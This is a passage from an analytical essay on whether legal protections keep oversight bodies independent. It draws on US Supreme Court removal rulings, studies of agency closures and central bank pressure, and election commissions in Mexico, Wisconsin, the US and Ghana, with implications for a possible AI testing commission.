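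Roberts also set a fairly high bar for "cause". Whether misconduct qualifies depends on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's work, and it must not be a pretext for finding someone more congenial. But he did not decide whether the accusations against Cook were true or whether they would amount to cause. Trump may try again, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still remove governors if they establish cause more carefully. Cook's term runs until 2038. When the Court ruled, there was no sign that the criminal investigation Pulte had asked for was moving forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*.

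Only Thomas argued that Cook's protection was unconstitutional. Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court should have ruled briefly on the few issues the lower courts had addressed. Amy Coney Barrett objected to the majority's discussion of the constitutional question, since the government had not challenged the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the constitutionality of the protection as part of the holding.

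### Is the exception principled?

Roberts based the Fed's special treatment on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and left private shareholders largely in control of both. Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts sees the Fed as continuing this tradition. It sets its own budget, and private regional banks share in its decisions.

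Justices on both sides found this unconvincing. Thomas pointed out that the early banks had no power to regulate anyone, whereas the Fed's board can fine banks up to $1 million a day and bar people from the industry. The FTC lost its protection because it had similar powers. He also argued that the Fed's designers had copied the German central bank and ridiculed the American tradition. Sotomayor agreed that the Fed should be protected but asked why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy.

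Another weakness of the precedent is that the president could remove the Second Bank directors most comparable to Cook. He appointed only five of the bank's 25 directors, and shareholders chose the rest. The president appoints all seven Fed governors, so Cook's closest counterparts are those five.

Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, arguing that doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. This is probably the better defence, but it is awkward in a legal opinion because the majority in *Slaughter* had just given little weight to the disruption its ruling would cause at other agencies.

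### Does insulation provoke its own destruction?

The best example for the practical argument comes from Roberts himself, who writes in the Supreme Court's opinion that the Second Bank's independence "was to prove its downfall". Jackson would not accept a national bank he couldn't control. He called this one a "hydra of corruption", vetoed its charter and then easily won re-election. A bank that answered to him might have survived. Instead, the country went almost 80 years without a central bank.

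The ruling for Humphrey's estate infuriated Roosevelt, and one of his advisers, Rexford Tugwell, later thought it might have been the main motive for the plan to add justices to the Court. In 1937, Roosevelt's committee on government management complained of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of irresponsible agencies, a phrase conservative justices were still quoting in 2026.

According to Gorsuch, Congress was willing to give independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases because it believed no president could easily use them. Each new power made control of the agencies more valuable. When the Court removed their protection from the president, those powers passed to him. Gorsuch, who voted for this result, worries that a company out of favour with the White House could now face several regulators acting together. An AI developer in a dispute with the administration has good reason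 to share that worry.

Still, the practical argument is hard to reconcile with the long quiet period between Roosevelt's dispute and Trump's. Congress began creating boards of this kind in 1887, and Sotomayor found hardly any presidential objections to their protection between those two disputes. If insulation reliably led to its own removal, more presidents should have attacked it. It is also unclear that direct control would have saved the boards' work, since a central bank that kept its charter by setting interest rates to please Jackson would no longer have served its purpose.

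### What follows for an American AI commission

Suppose Congress created an AI commission with five members, staggered seven-year terms and a limit of three members from any party. It could make safety rules, fine developers and sue those who refused to cooperate. These powers are close to those Roberts listed for the FTC, so a new president could almost certainly dismiss every member on the first day. Roberts writes in a footnote to the Supreme Court's ruling on Cook that a term without removal protection is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor", so the fixed terms would make members leave eventually but would not stop a president from dismissing them sooner.

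The commission could not rely on the Fed's exception. No AI body has a predecessor from 1791, and copying the Fed's private ownership and separate budget would not create one. The majority tied the exception to monetary policy, though the commission's supporters might argue that people must trust test results as they trust money. Giving the job to the Fed probably wouldn't work either because, according to another footnote, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

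A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of staying independent of the president. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and Roberts suggested that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may fall outside the president's control. Thomas declined to join that part of the opinion, so it has five votes. The three dissenters would presumably allow at least as much.

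It is uncertain how far this protects an AI tester. Sotomayor expects the Chemical Safety Board to lose its independence even though it also investigates dangers. A tester with the power to demand models would be in a harder position than one that relied on companies to volunteer them. Roberts treats suing on the government's behalf as a core executive power, so the tester might need the Justice Department, which the president controls, to take an uncooperative company to court.

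Congress keeps other tools whatever the commission's status. The Senate can refuse to confirm a poor nominee. A statute can require the commission to run certain tests and publish the results by a set date. A president could dismiss the members the day before, but their successors would still have to meet the requirement. Congress can also attach conditions to the commission's funding, and because it votes on most agencies' running costs every year, it has regular chances to ask about a missing report.

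Taking powers back is much harder than withholding them. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet because Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto any attempt to reclaim it. If every member voted, overriding that veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

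## Does legal protection stop a hostile government?

Laws are hard to pass, which helps a president keep a power and should also help an agency survive. Defenders of legal protection rely on this, while critics expect a determined government to find another way to influence the agency. Researchers have tested the argument by counting closures of public bodies, mostly American ones, and by looking for signs of political pressure on central banks. In these studies, legal protection did fairly well at preventing closures but badly at preventing political pressure.

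### How often governments close agencies

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never disappear. Much of the evidence came from Herbert Kaufman, who in 1976 compared the agencies inside American cabinet departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies on his lists, only 27 had disappeared.

Lewis explained in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that comparing the 1923 and 1973 lists misses many closures. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1960, for example, is on neither list. The total of 421 is also misleading. According to a later article by Lewis, the 27 agencies that disappeared were about 15% of those that existed in 1923, so more than half of the 421 must have appeared only on the 1973 list and could not have been counted as closed.

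Lewis drew up his own list from the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of agencies that no longer exist. The list covers 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and leaves out advisory commissions and a few other types. He reports that 62% had closed by the end of 1997, but his count of 251 closures gives 59%, as do the slightly revised figures in his later article. By comparison, Kaufman's 27 of 421 is 6%.

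Lewis used the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. A simple percentage of agencies closed would make new agencies look too durable, since one founded in 1996 had hardly any time to close before the count ended. If 10 of 100 agencies close in their first year and 9 in their second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 were left at the start of the second. Lewis's data contain 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years (one for each year that each agency existed), or just under 4% a year. At a steady 4%, an agency would have about two chances in three of lasting ten years and one in eight of lasting fifty.

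In these data, Lewis treats an organisation that carries on in some form as dead only if its name, location and functions have all changed. Renaming an agency, or moving the whole agency to a new location, doesn't count as a death.

Under this rule, the US AI centre counts as surviving because it is still part of NIST, despite its new names and mandate. The removal of its director and the pause in its public reports would not appear in the data. If the administration moved the centre into the White House and changed its name and mandate again, Lewis would have to record a closure, even if most of the staff moved with it.

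### What a change of party does

Lewis mainly wanted to know whether political turnover leads to agencies being abolished. For each agency and year, he recorded whether the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. He did the same for the House majority, and also recorded whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

A president from the other party raised the yearly risk by about 67%, for example from 3% to 5%. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both branches as it was under divided government. A new House majority made little difference by itself.

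An agency was most at risk when the party that founded it had controlled both branches and the other party then won both. Lewis says this raised the hazard rate, the risk of closing in a given year, by 236%, but he seems to have added separate percentages to get that figure. Effects multiply in this kind of model, so his published estimates imply a risk nearly five times as high as under divided government, when agencies are safest. An agency was about 2.8 times as likely to close in a given year under full control by the other party as under full control by the party that founded it.

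Lewis repeated the analysis using scores for politicians' ideology instead of party labels and got similar results. A large shift in the president's ideology raised the hazard rate by 46%. The rate was also well over twice as high in wartime, when presidents have more freedom to reorganise the government.

Governments also close agencies whose work they support. The Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four smaller narcotics agencies, a change that supporters of stricter enforcement preferred. Lewis can't separate such closures from hostile ones. This may partly explain why agencies were at risk even when their own side held both branches.

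One of his examples, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, is a fairly close match for an AI tester. It was a research body inside the Agriculture Department. Its predictions of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. After Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the bureau and divided its work between two other services. The change of party in the White House only partly explains the closure, because most Southern conservatives in Congress were then Democrats. The bureau had made enemies in both parties, but no administration acted on their complaints until Eisenhower's.

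### Which protections went with a longer life

An agency created by statute was about half as likely to close in a given year as one created by the executive alone. In his 2004 article, Lewis compared five protections against presidential control, using nearly the same list of agencies. The table shows his estimates for four of these protections.

| Protection | Share of agencies that had it | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
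|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than without it |
| Exemption from the White House's normal budget review | 9% | About 60%, compared with 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| Limits on how many seats one party can hold | 5% | More than twice as high as without it |

The fifth protection, exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies, seemed the most effective. But only one exempt agency ever closed, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, so Lewis advises caution about the size of the effect.

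The fifty-year figures are projections, because the data cover 52 years and hardly any agency could have reached fifty in that time. Some of the groups are also very small. For example, only 23 agencies had limits on party seats. The evidence for fixed terms is weak by the usual statistical standards.

Other things being equal, an agency with a single head was about three times as likely to last fifty years as one run by a commission. Lewis suggests that commissions are easy targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. But commissions with both fixed terms and party limits did much better than other agencies.

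In Lewis's year-by-year estimates, a statute multiplies an agency's risk of closure by about 0.54, while a president from the other party multiplies it by about 1.65. Together they multiply it by about 0.9, so an agency with a statute was slightly safer under a hostile president than an agency without one was under a friendly president. On these figures, a statute offsets the added risk from a hostile president, but perhaps not from a hostile Congress as well.

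This calculation assumes that a statute reduces the risk by the same proportion whoever is in power. Lewis does not report a test of that assumption, although it is close to the main question. He did check whether statutes gave less protection under Republican presidents. He estimated that they did, but the estimate was too uncertain to mean much.

Congress also chooses which agencies to protect, and it may favor those with the strongest supporters. Those agencies might have lasted without protection. Lewis accounts for an agency's type of work, its size and the politics when it was founded. He also wanted to measure support among the people it served, but had no way to do so.

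His figures also predate the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so fixed terms probably offer less protection now. A president still needs Congress to abolish an agency created by statute, so the part of his result about statutes should hold up better.

Lewis classed 58% of the agencies on the list as products of executive action, so most had no such protection. Drawing on research with William Howell, he argues that the growth of such agencies has made it easier for presidents to reorganise the government. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that, among these agencies, those a president created by executive order were the most fragile. Those a department created for itself, as the Commerce Department did with its AI institute, were safer, but their estimated risk was still almost twice that of agencies with a statute.

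Legal protection that works against one branch of government can be useless against another. The Office of Technology Assessment, a statutory body that advised Congress on the effects of new technology, was well protected from presidents because it belonged to the legislative branch and was exempt from the White House's budget review. But in 1995 the Republicans who had just won control of Congress closed it. They cited the need for savings, though many of them also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

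### Age and budgets

Carpenter and Lewis think an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise as failures come to light, and fall again for agencies that have avoided them. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare failures, such as a scandal or a disaster, and closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, so it makes sense for them to wait and see. Carpenter and Lewis reject both the theory that agencies become safer with age as they gather supporters and the theory that they are safest at birth, when the coalition that founded them is still in power.

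The records of 398 agencies fit this pattern fairly well. Carpenter and Lewis are less clear about when the risk peaks. Their most direct estimate is about five years, but in their conclusion they give twelve. The US AI centre turned three in November 2026, so on either figure its riskiest years are still to come.

The pattern remains after accounting for changes of party, so new governments arriving after a few years do not fully explain it. But the data did not cover scandals or failures, so there was no way to check whether closures followed them. Something else that happens in an agency's first decade might produce the same curve.

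Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was large, even though politicians nearly always say that closing an agency will save money. Their estimates imply that an improvement of about $100 billion in the federal balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a hazard rate of closure about 50% higher. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff, move the work elsewhere and perhaps win over the agency's supporters with other spending. The effect shrinks when Carpenter and Lewis account for the number of new agencies, so some of it may come from larger reorganisations in years when money is plentiful.

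This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study counts only formal closures. An agency that loses most of its budget but keeps its name still counts as surviving. The study argues that such cases are rare and often end in formal closure anyway. Even so, a government short of money might close fewer agencies and severely cut the budgets of more, and a count of closures would then make the agencies look safer.

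### Closures in Britain

A British government with a majority can pass laws more easily, so an unfriendly one should be much more dangerous to public bodies. Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested this in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, using 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. They left out executive agencies, which deliver services under ministers.

There were 420 closures, or about 7% a year, nearly twice the American rate. The comparison is rough because Greasley and Hanretty include advisory committees, which Lewis left out, and count mergers and splits as closures. They define closure broadly because a body's reputation belongs to a particular named organisation. If a merger or a new name makes people judge the body afresh, some of the old body's value has been lost.

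Each body falls into one of four groups, according to the main reason it exists. Regulators, such as those for water and energy, exist partly to assure investors that the rules won't suddenly change. A second group exists to show that decisions are fair. The Arts Council, for example, awards grants at arm's length from ministers. A third group supplies expert knowledge, and a fourth represents consumers or other interests.

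Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators had about half the yearly risk of closure of the representative bodies, which supports the idea that governments are reluctant to close a body that makes their promises believable. The corresponding reductions were about 27% for the fairness bodies and 24% for the expert ones, but both estimates were less certain, and the study could not show that regulators outlast those two groups. Lewis also found that American regulatory agencies lasted longer than others, with a 48% chance of reaching fifty years compared with 25%.

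An adviser on AI risk would probably belong to the expert group, where the evidence of extra protection is weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute would not be in the data, because it is part of a government department.

Greasley and Hanretty found no sign that British public bodies were more likely to be closed when the government's politics had shifted further to the left or right since their founding. They measured this shift by comparing budget speeches. Right-wing governments closed more bodies at most levels of debt, but they didn't single out those that their opponents had founded.

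Greasley and Hanretty offer three explanations. British governments may not design bodies to serve their own side. They may hold back because they expect their opponents to retaliate later, much as in de Figueiredo's truce. Or the bodies may follow each new government's wishes so closely that closing them would achieve little. The last explanation is worrying because it would mean that bodies survive by giving up some of their independence.

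The study has some weaknesses. It could observe only one change of governing party between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. When the two researchers classified bodies separately, they agreed on a body's main purpose only 76% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, but the boundaries between the groups are evidently unclear.

A count of closures misses agencies that survive but lose powers, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. A Labour government set it up in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to separate food safety from the ministry that promoted farming. The agency soon showed its independence by refusing to back ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. In 2010 the new Conservative-led government reportedly considered abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling, where it had opposed the interests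 of retailers, and for checking that food was what sellers claimed. The National Audit Office later linked those changes to the scandal over horse meat in products sold as beef.

### Pressure on central banks

Governments almost never abolish central banks, so researchers have to look for subtler attacks. Analysts at *The Economist*'s forecasting arm write regular reports on each country's economy, which mention when a government pressures its central bank.

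Binder, in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International covering 118 central banks. For each bank in each quarter, she recorded whether they reported government pressure and, if so, whether the bank was resisting or giving in.

Between 2010 and early 2019, 39% of the banks (about 46) faced at least one report of pressure. The share under pressure averaged around 5% per quarter and peaked at 14% in the first quarter of 2019, the last in the data. In more than 90% of cases, the government wanted easier money, as the theory of the inflation temptation predicts.

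Binder found that central banks with strong legal independence faced political pressure about as often as those without it. The exception was in lower-income countries, where stronger laws went with slightly less pressure. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with closer electoral competition or more checks on the executive. Nationalist governments were especially likely to apply it.

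Legal protection may still be useful even if it doesn't reduce reports of political pressure. First, a government has no need to complain in public about a central bank that already obeys it, so a bank's independence may itself lead to more reports of pressure. Second, a law might help a bank resist pressure without preventing it. Suppose 100 banks have strong laws and 100 have weak ones, and governments press 20 in each group. If 5 of the strongly protected banks give in and 15 of the others do, the strong laws have kept 10 banks from giving in.

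Binder records resistance and surrender separately, which helps with this problem, but an analyst often can't tell whether a bank cut rates because of pressure or because it thought a cut was right. Her inflation results offer less support for legal protection, since inflation was higher and lasted longer where pressure was reported, while legal independence made no comparable difference. If strong laws were helping many banks resist without anyone noticing, we would expect some sign of it in prices.

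A later study used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports and focused on populist governments. Populists were more likely than other politicians to press the central bank in public, unless financial markets held them back, and more likely to get concessions on interest rates. The study models the dispute as a negotiation in which each side weighs what it would lose in an open fight. In this model, populists can often make a nominally independent bank obey without changing its legal status. The finding that markets can restrain populists also fits the argument that an independent body needs people who can punish a government for interfering.

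### When politicians choose the governor

Changes of central bank governor are easier to observe than private pressure. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell examined 132 changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 for their International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026). They first set aside routine changes with no reported friction or political favour. Each of the three then independently read the news about every remaining case to judge the motive. They did not count departures over personal scandals as political.

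They classed 50 of the changes, or 38%, as politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. It was at least three-quarters in four emerging markets, while eleven of the 28 economies had no politically motivated changes. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others.

The legal independence of a country's central bank barely predicted how often this happened. One reason may be that many political changes of governor break no law. India's central bank governor, Raghuram Rajan, left in 2016 after weeks of public attacks. His predecessors over the previous two decades had all received two-year extensions, but he left at the end of his three-year term, so a rule against early dismissal would not have helped him.

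Governors appointed in political changes were also less likely to have come mainly from central banking (32%, compared with 56% in routine changes) and more likely to belong to a political party when they started (30%, compared with about 5%).

After the announcement of a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Economic growth also picked up for a while, which helps explain why politicians make such changes. For each extra percentage point of inflation they expected, professional forecasters expected an ordinary governor to set interest rates about 0.73 points higher, but a politically chosen governor to set them only about 0.49 points higher.

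The long-term damage depended heavily on whom the government appointed. Bolhuis and colleagues distinguished between unorthodox governors and orthodox ones, who use conventional tools and stay out of government finance. In the two years after a political appointment, forecasts of inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point relative to similar countries if the governor was unorthodox, but hardly changed if the governor was orthodox. A government can therefore make a political appointment and preserve much of the bank's credibility if it chooses someone investors trust.

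That comparison has weaknesses. Bolhuis and colleagues used a language model to gather news from each governor's whole time in office, then classified the governor as orthodox or unorthodox. A governor who tolerated high inflation was probably more likely to be labelled unorthodox, so the label may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain. Only 18 of the political appointments were unorthodox, and the estimates for inflation are very uncertain. Governments may also replace governors when the economy is already in trouble. The researchers allow for earlier trends, but they can't account for everything a worried government knew at the time.

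### A long life without free judgement

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because abolishing an agency is different from getting it to make concessions. A government must win a legislative vote to abolish an agency protected by statute, but a minister can phone to press for a softer report or a lower interest rate without the legislature's approval.

Legal protection may even push politicians to interfere through appointments instead of direct orders. Bolhuis and colleagues cite research by Vasso Ioannidou and others which found that reforms giving central banks more operational independence were associated with more politically motivated appointments. A government that can no longer give the bank orders has more reason to care who runs it, which may explain the link.

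The Federal Election Commission fits this account well. It was established by statute, has limits on party seats and can bypass the normal White House budget review. In Lewis's data, agencies with each of these features tended to last longer. It would count as a survivor in any study of closures, even though it lost its quorum in 2025.

Bodies may also survive because they obey the government. A government has little reason to close a body that gives way whenever it is pressed hard. Long survival would then be weak evidence of independence, and might even suggest a lack of it. Greasley and Hanretty raise this possibility for Britain, though they have no measure of how far the bodies gave in.

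Still, the law can protect more than an organisation's existence. Protection from removal has so far kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board, where she can vote on interest rates, though it does not stop a president from choosing a more agreeable person for the next vacancy. General indices of legal independence combine many such rules into one score, which can easily hide the effect of a rule that works against one kind of attack.

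The two sets of studies are hard to compare because the closure studies look at bodies within one country, under the same courts and constitution, while the central bank studies look across countries with different courts, parties and economies. Countries with a history of interference may also pass stronger laws in response. If so, stronger laws could reduce interference and still show no correlation with it across countries.

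There is therefore fairly good evidence that a statute makes formal closure less likely, but much weaker evidence that legal protection helps officials reach unwelcome conclusions. The central bank studies give little reason to be confident that it does, though they don't prove that it has no effect on judgement.

### What data would settle the question

Nobody has recorded both closures and interference for the same large group of bodies. A better study would follow each body year by year and record which protections were in force, whether its opponents held power and what they tried to do to it. It would need to cover unfilled seats, budget cuts and delayed reports as well as dismissals and closures. Researchers could then test whether each protection works better or worse under a hostile government. Lewis and his successors mostly had to assume the answer.

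The hardest thing to measure is whether a body changed its decision under pressure. A central bank's interest rate decisions are poor evidence because more than one decision is usually defensible. Comparing staff advice with the final decision would reveal more, especially if the gap between them widened after a change of government. For an AI tester, the equivalent would be to compare the draft report with the published one, alongside the date testing finished and a record of who asked for changes.

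Sudden changes in the law would help show whether legal protection causes independence or merely accompanies it. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* is a promising case because in June 2026 it undermined the removal protection of many American boards at once. Researchers could compare those boards' decisions before and after the ruling with decisions at the Federal Reserve, which kept its protection, and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had no written protection. If removal protection had helped the boards decide independently, those that lost it should move towards the president's wishes more than the other two bodies.

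The test would be imperfect. President Trump had been dismissing board members since early 2025, so some boards probably changed their behaviour before the ruling. The test would also start with only one president, and it would take several years and at least one change of party in the White House to learn whether the boards follow every president or only him.

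## Party seats or neutral members: the record of election commissions

A statute makes an oversight body harder to close, but it can't make the losing side accept the body's decisions. Election commissions can help show what leads losers to accept a decision, because they have to announce a loser every few years. Much of the argument about these commissions concerns who should sit on their boards.

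Some countries give rival parties seats on the commission, or let them choose its members, so that each side can watch the others. Other countries keep party people out and appoint judges, academics or career officials, in the hope that nobody can call them partisan. A few mix the two, such as the UK, where parties put forward a minority of the Electoral Commission's members.

A board of party members can deadlock and fail to act. Its members can also agree on things that suit all their parties, for instance weak enforcement of campaign finance rules or rules that keep new parties out. A neutral board avoids most of these problems, but no party has its own member on the board to vouch for a ruling it dislikes. If the government then defends the board, the opposition takes the defence as proof of bias.

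### Mexico's party watchdogs

Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute was for years a standard example of a successful neutral board. In 1996 the interior minister left its council, and control passed to nine people who belonged to no party and had to be approved by two-thirds of the lower house. The council then ran the elections of 1997 and 2000, and the losers accepted both results. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), after seven decades in power, lost its majority in Congress in the first and the presidency in the second.

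Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008), in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*, doubted that neutrality was the reason. The parties had informally agreed to share out the nominations. No party named a majority, and each could veto the others' candidates. They also gave a generous share to the most distrustful party, the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD). In 1996 the PRD held 13% of the seats in the lower house and the PRI 60%, but each sponsored three councillors.

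The study covers 1,699 council votes between 1996 and 2006. The council was unanimous in 971 of them, so only the other 728 could show differences between members. From those, Estévez and colleagues estimated each councillor's position on a single scale, placing people who often voted together close to each other. Eighteen of the 20 councillors stood where their sponsorship would predict, whereas those with the same sponsor should have been scattered along the scale if sponsors didn't matter. On the first council, nominees of the left took the first three places and nominees of the conservative National Action Party (PAN) the next two. A random order would produce that about three times in a thousand, though some other orders would also have counted as support for the theory.

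Parties had ways to encourage councillors to stay loyal to the party that chose them. A search of one newspaper's archive found 41 threats of impeachment, and 13 of the 20 councillors received at least one. Several later took jobs or candidacies from the party that had sponsored them. Even so, two or more councillors opposed the majority in fewer than 16% of all votes. Estévez and colleagues call the councillors "party watchdogs". A party could tolerate an occasional bad ruling because its nominee had been there to argue and would have raised the alarm about anything worse.

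In 2003 the PRD demanded the council's presidency for one of its nominees. The talks broke down, and the other parties filled all nine seats without the PRD, which immediately accused the institute of lacking autonomy. When its candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost the 2006 presidential election by less than one percentage point, the party refused to concede. Afterwards half of PRD voters disputed that Mexico was a democracy, compared with just under a quarter of PRI voters and 16% of PAN voters.

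The new council voted less along party lines than the old one. The PRI's nominees all voted the same way in 87% of contested votes on the old council, but in only 35% on the new one. Yet the PRD rejected the new council, where it had no nominees, after accepting the old one, where it had some. This is only one case, and any party might have struggled to accept so narrow a defeat. Estévez and colleagues conjecture that, in new democracies, boards that embrace party conflict do better than boards that try to keep it out.

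### When one side can fill the seats alone

The Mexican arrangement worked because no party could reach two-thirds by itself. A 2014 reform turned the institute into the National Electoral Institute (INE), with eleven councillors serving nine years, but kept the two-thirds rule. In 2023 the parties couldn't agree on anyone, so the lower house chose the INE's new president, Guadalupe Taddei, and three other councillors by lottery, as Mexico News Daily reported. The PAN's leader still called the method a "severe blow to our democracy". His party had accused the committee that drew up the shortlists of favouring Morena, the governing party that López Obrador had founded, and a lottery can't correct bias in the shortlists.

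Morena and two smaller allies then won the 2024 elections with a majority of the vote, but less than two-thirds. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* explains how they still got two-thirds of the seats. Mexico limits how far a party's share of seats may exceed its share of votes, but applies the limit to each party separately. The allies spread their winning candidates among themselves so that no party broke the limit, although the coalition's combined excess was more than double the limit. The electoral authorities allowed this over the opposition's objections, and the opposition lost its veto over constitutional amendments.

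It also lost its say over the INE's membership. In April 2026 the coalition filled three of the eleven seats by 334 votes to 127, according to The Rio Times (2026). In October Taddei said she would resign over claims about contracts and conflicts of interest, which she called unproven (The Rio Times' *Mexico's Election Chief to Resign on 26 Oct* (2026)). *La Cámara de Diputados ya espera la renuncia de Taddei al INE* (Castellanos, 2026) reported that the PAN and another opposition party, Citizens' Movement, wanted an open process to choose her successor, without party quotas. The PAN had sponsored four councillors under the quotas of 2003, and it seems to have come to favour neutrality once it could no longer count on a share of the seats.

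Mexico's ruling party, Morena, rejected the opposition's conditions on 18 November, leaving the National Electoral Institute (INE) without a permanent head (The Rio Times, *Mexico Ruling Party Rejects Vote Chief Terms*, 2026). Twelve days later, the INE decided to keep the existing rules on allocating seats for the June 2027 midterm elections. *MEXICO* (Grace, 2026) describes opposition protests against the decision and President Claudia Sheinbaum's defence of it.

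Morena's coalition allies still provide some restraint. According to *Sheinbaum Says She Will Present Her Electoral Reform Proposal Again* (Olivares Alonso and Hernández, 2026), Sheinbaum says that other parties, including these allies, blocked her two attempts at electoral reform to protect the seats they win through proportional representation. The small allies need some of the existing rules, but this protection is weaker than the old one because they have no obvious reason to insist on councillors whom the opposition trusts.

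### Wisconsin tries both designs

Wisconsin replaced a neutral board with a party-balanced one, so the two can be compared in the same state. In 2007, after a scandal over legislative staff who campaigned on public time, legislators voted almost unanimously to create a Government Accountability Board of six retired judges to oversee elections and ethics.

Most of the opposition to the board came from Republicans. The board handled the petitions to recall Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, and then took part in an investigation into whether his campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups. The state Supreme Court stopped that investigation in 2015. Republicans accused the board of bias and complained that its judges followed the staff's lead. That year they held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and they voted to abolish the board. Democrats objected but didn't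 have the votes to save it.

An Elections Commission with three Republicans and three Democrats replaced it in mid-2016, along with a separate commission for ethics. Republicans had designed the new body, but many turned against it after Donald Trump lost the state in 2020. One complaint was that during the pandemic it had told local clerks to mail ballots to nursing homes instead of sending the officials state law required. A Republican county sheriff wanted prosecutors to charge five of the six commissioners, and candidates for governor in 2022 promised to abolish the commission.

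The most discouraging part is the experience of Dean Knudson, a Republican commissioner who, as a legislator, had helped write the law creating the commission. He accepted that Joe Biden had won Wisconsin, and in 2022 he resigned, saying that people in his own party had branded him a false Republican for it. The theory of party seats is that losers will believe a commissioner from their own party, but many of them decided that Knudson had changed sides.

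Party seats also produced a deadlock in 2023, when the three Republican members voted to reappoint the commission's administrator, Meagan Wolfe. The three Democrats abstained, leaving the motion one vote short, so that she could stay on past the end of her term without a confirmation vote in the Republican-controlled Senate. The Senate voted to dismiss her anyway. In February 2025 the state Supreme Court ruled that she could remain.

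The party-balanced commission has already outlasted the judges' board, which survived about eight years, but its party seats may not be the only reason. Republicans controlled the whole state government when they abolished the judges' board. Since 2019, a Democratic governor has been able to veto any bill to abolish the commission. Divided government also protected agencies in Lewis's federal data.

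### Ties and empty seats at the Federal Election Commission

Congress designed the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), created after the Watergate scandal, so that its votes could tie. Four of its six members must agree before it can pursue a case, which prevents either party from using it to target the other. But this rule causes more deadlocks as the parties' members move further apart. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who left in 2017, calculated that members had split evenly on 30% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2016, up from about 3% in 2006. Republican members replied that they disagreed honestly about what the law allowed, and that most votes still produced a majority.

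A tie usually means that nobody investigates, so a party that prefers weak enforcement gets what it wants by holding its three votes together. Empty seats had also left the FEC without a quorum three times between 2008 and 2020, before it lost its quorum again in 2025. Neither party much fears the commission, so they have had little reason to abolish it.

### Ghana's parties change places

Ghana chose neutral members. The president appoints all seven electoral commissioners, the constitution forbids anyone to direct them, and the chair can serve until age 70. While Kwadwo Afari-Gyan was chair, the commission oversaw two changes of government, in 2000 and 2008, and earned a high reputation.

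Ghana's two main parties, the New Patriotic Party (NPP) and the National Democratic Congress (NDC), take turns complaining about the country's Electoral Commission. Ibrahim (2023), in *Partisan Political Party Attitudes Towards the Electoral Commission of Ghana*, finds that each party insists on the commission's legal right to act as it sees fit when the party is in government, but demands that the commission consult everyone once the party is out of office.

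The disputes over the chair follow this pattern closely. The NPP challenged the 2012 result in a televised case that lasted about eight months. The Supreme Court upheld the result but exposed many clerical errors. Some in the NPP portrayed Afari-Gyan as an NDC sympathiser, although his commission had twice declared the NPP the winner. In 2015 an NDC president appointed Charlotte Osei to succeed him, without broad consultation. NPP members threatened to remove her if they won, and one of the party's MPs alleged that she had traded sex for the job. The NPP won, and its president dismissed her in 2018 after a committee set up by the chief justice found that she had broken procurement rules. When Jean Mensa took over, the NDC said that the NPP had "appointed its own referee".

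The parties are more consistent about some of the rules. The NDC has steadily supported letting registered voters vouch for people without identity papers. The NPP opposed this when out of power. In government, it consistently sided with the commission, accepting the system in 2020 and later backing the commission's plan to end it.

Ghana once contained these quarrels through an Inter-Party Advisory Committee, which from 1994 brought the commission together with equal numbers of delegates from each party. The committee had no legal power, but Asiedu Nketia, the NDC's general secretary, recalled that the commission treated its decisions as virtually binding. He counted about eleven meetings in the first year, and more than forty changes to the electoral system, including transparent ballot boxes and voters' photographs on the register. The NDC was in government then, and the smaller parties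 often ganged up on it. He thought losing those arguments had been useful because it checked the abuse of office.

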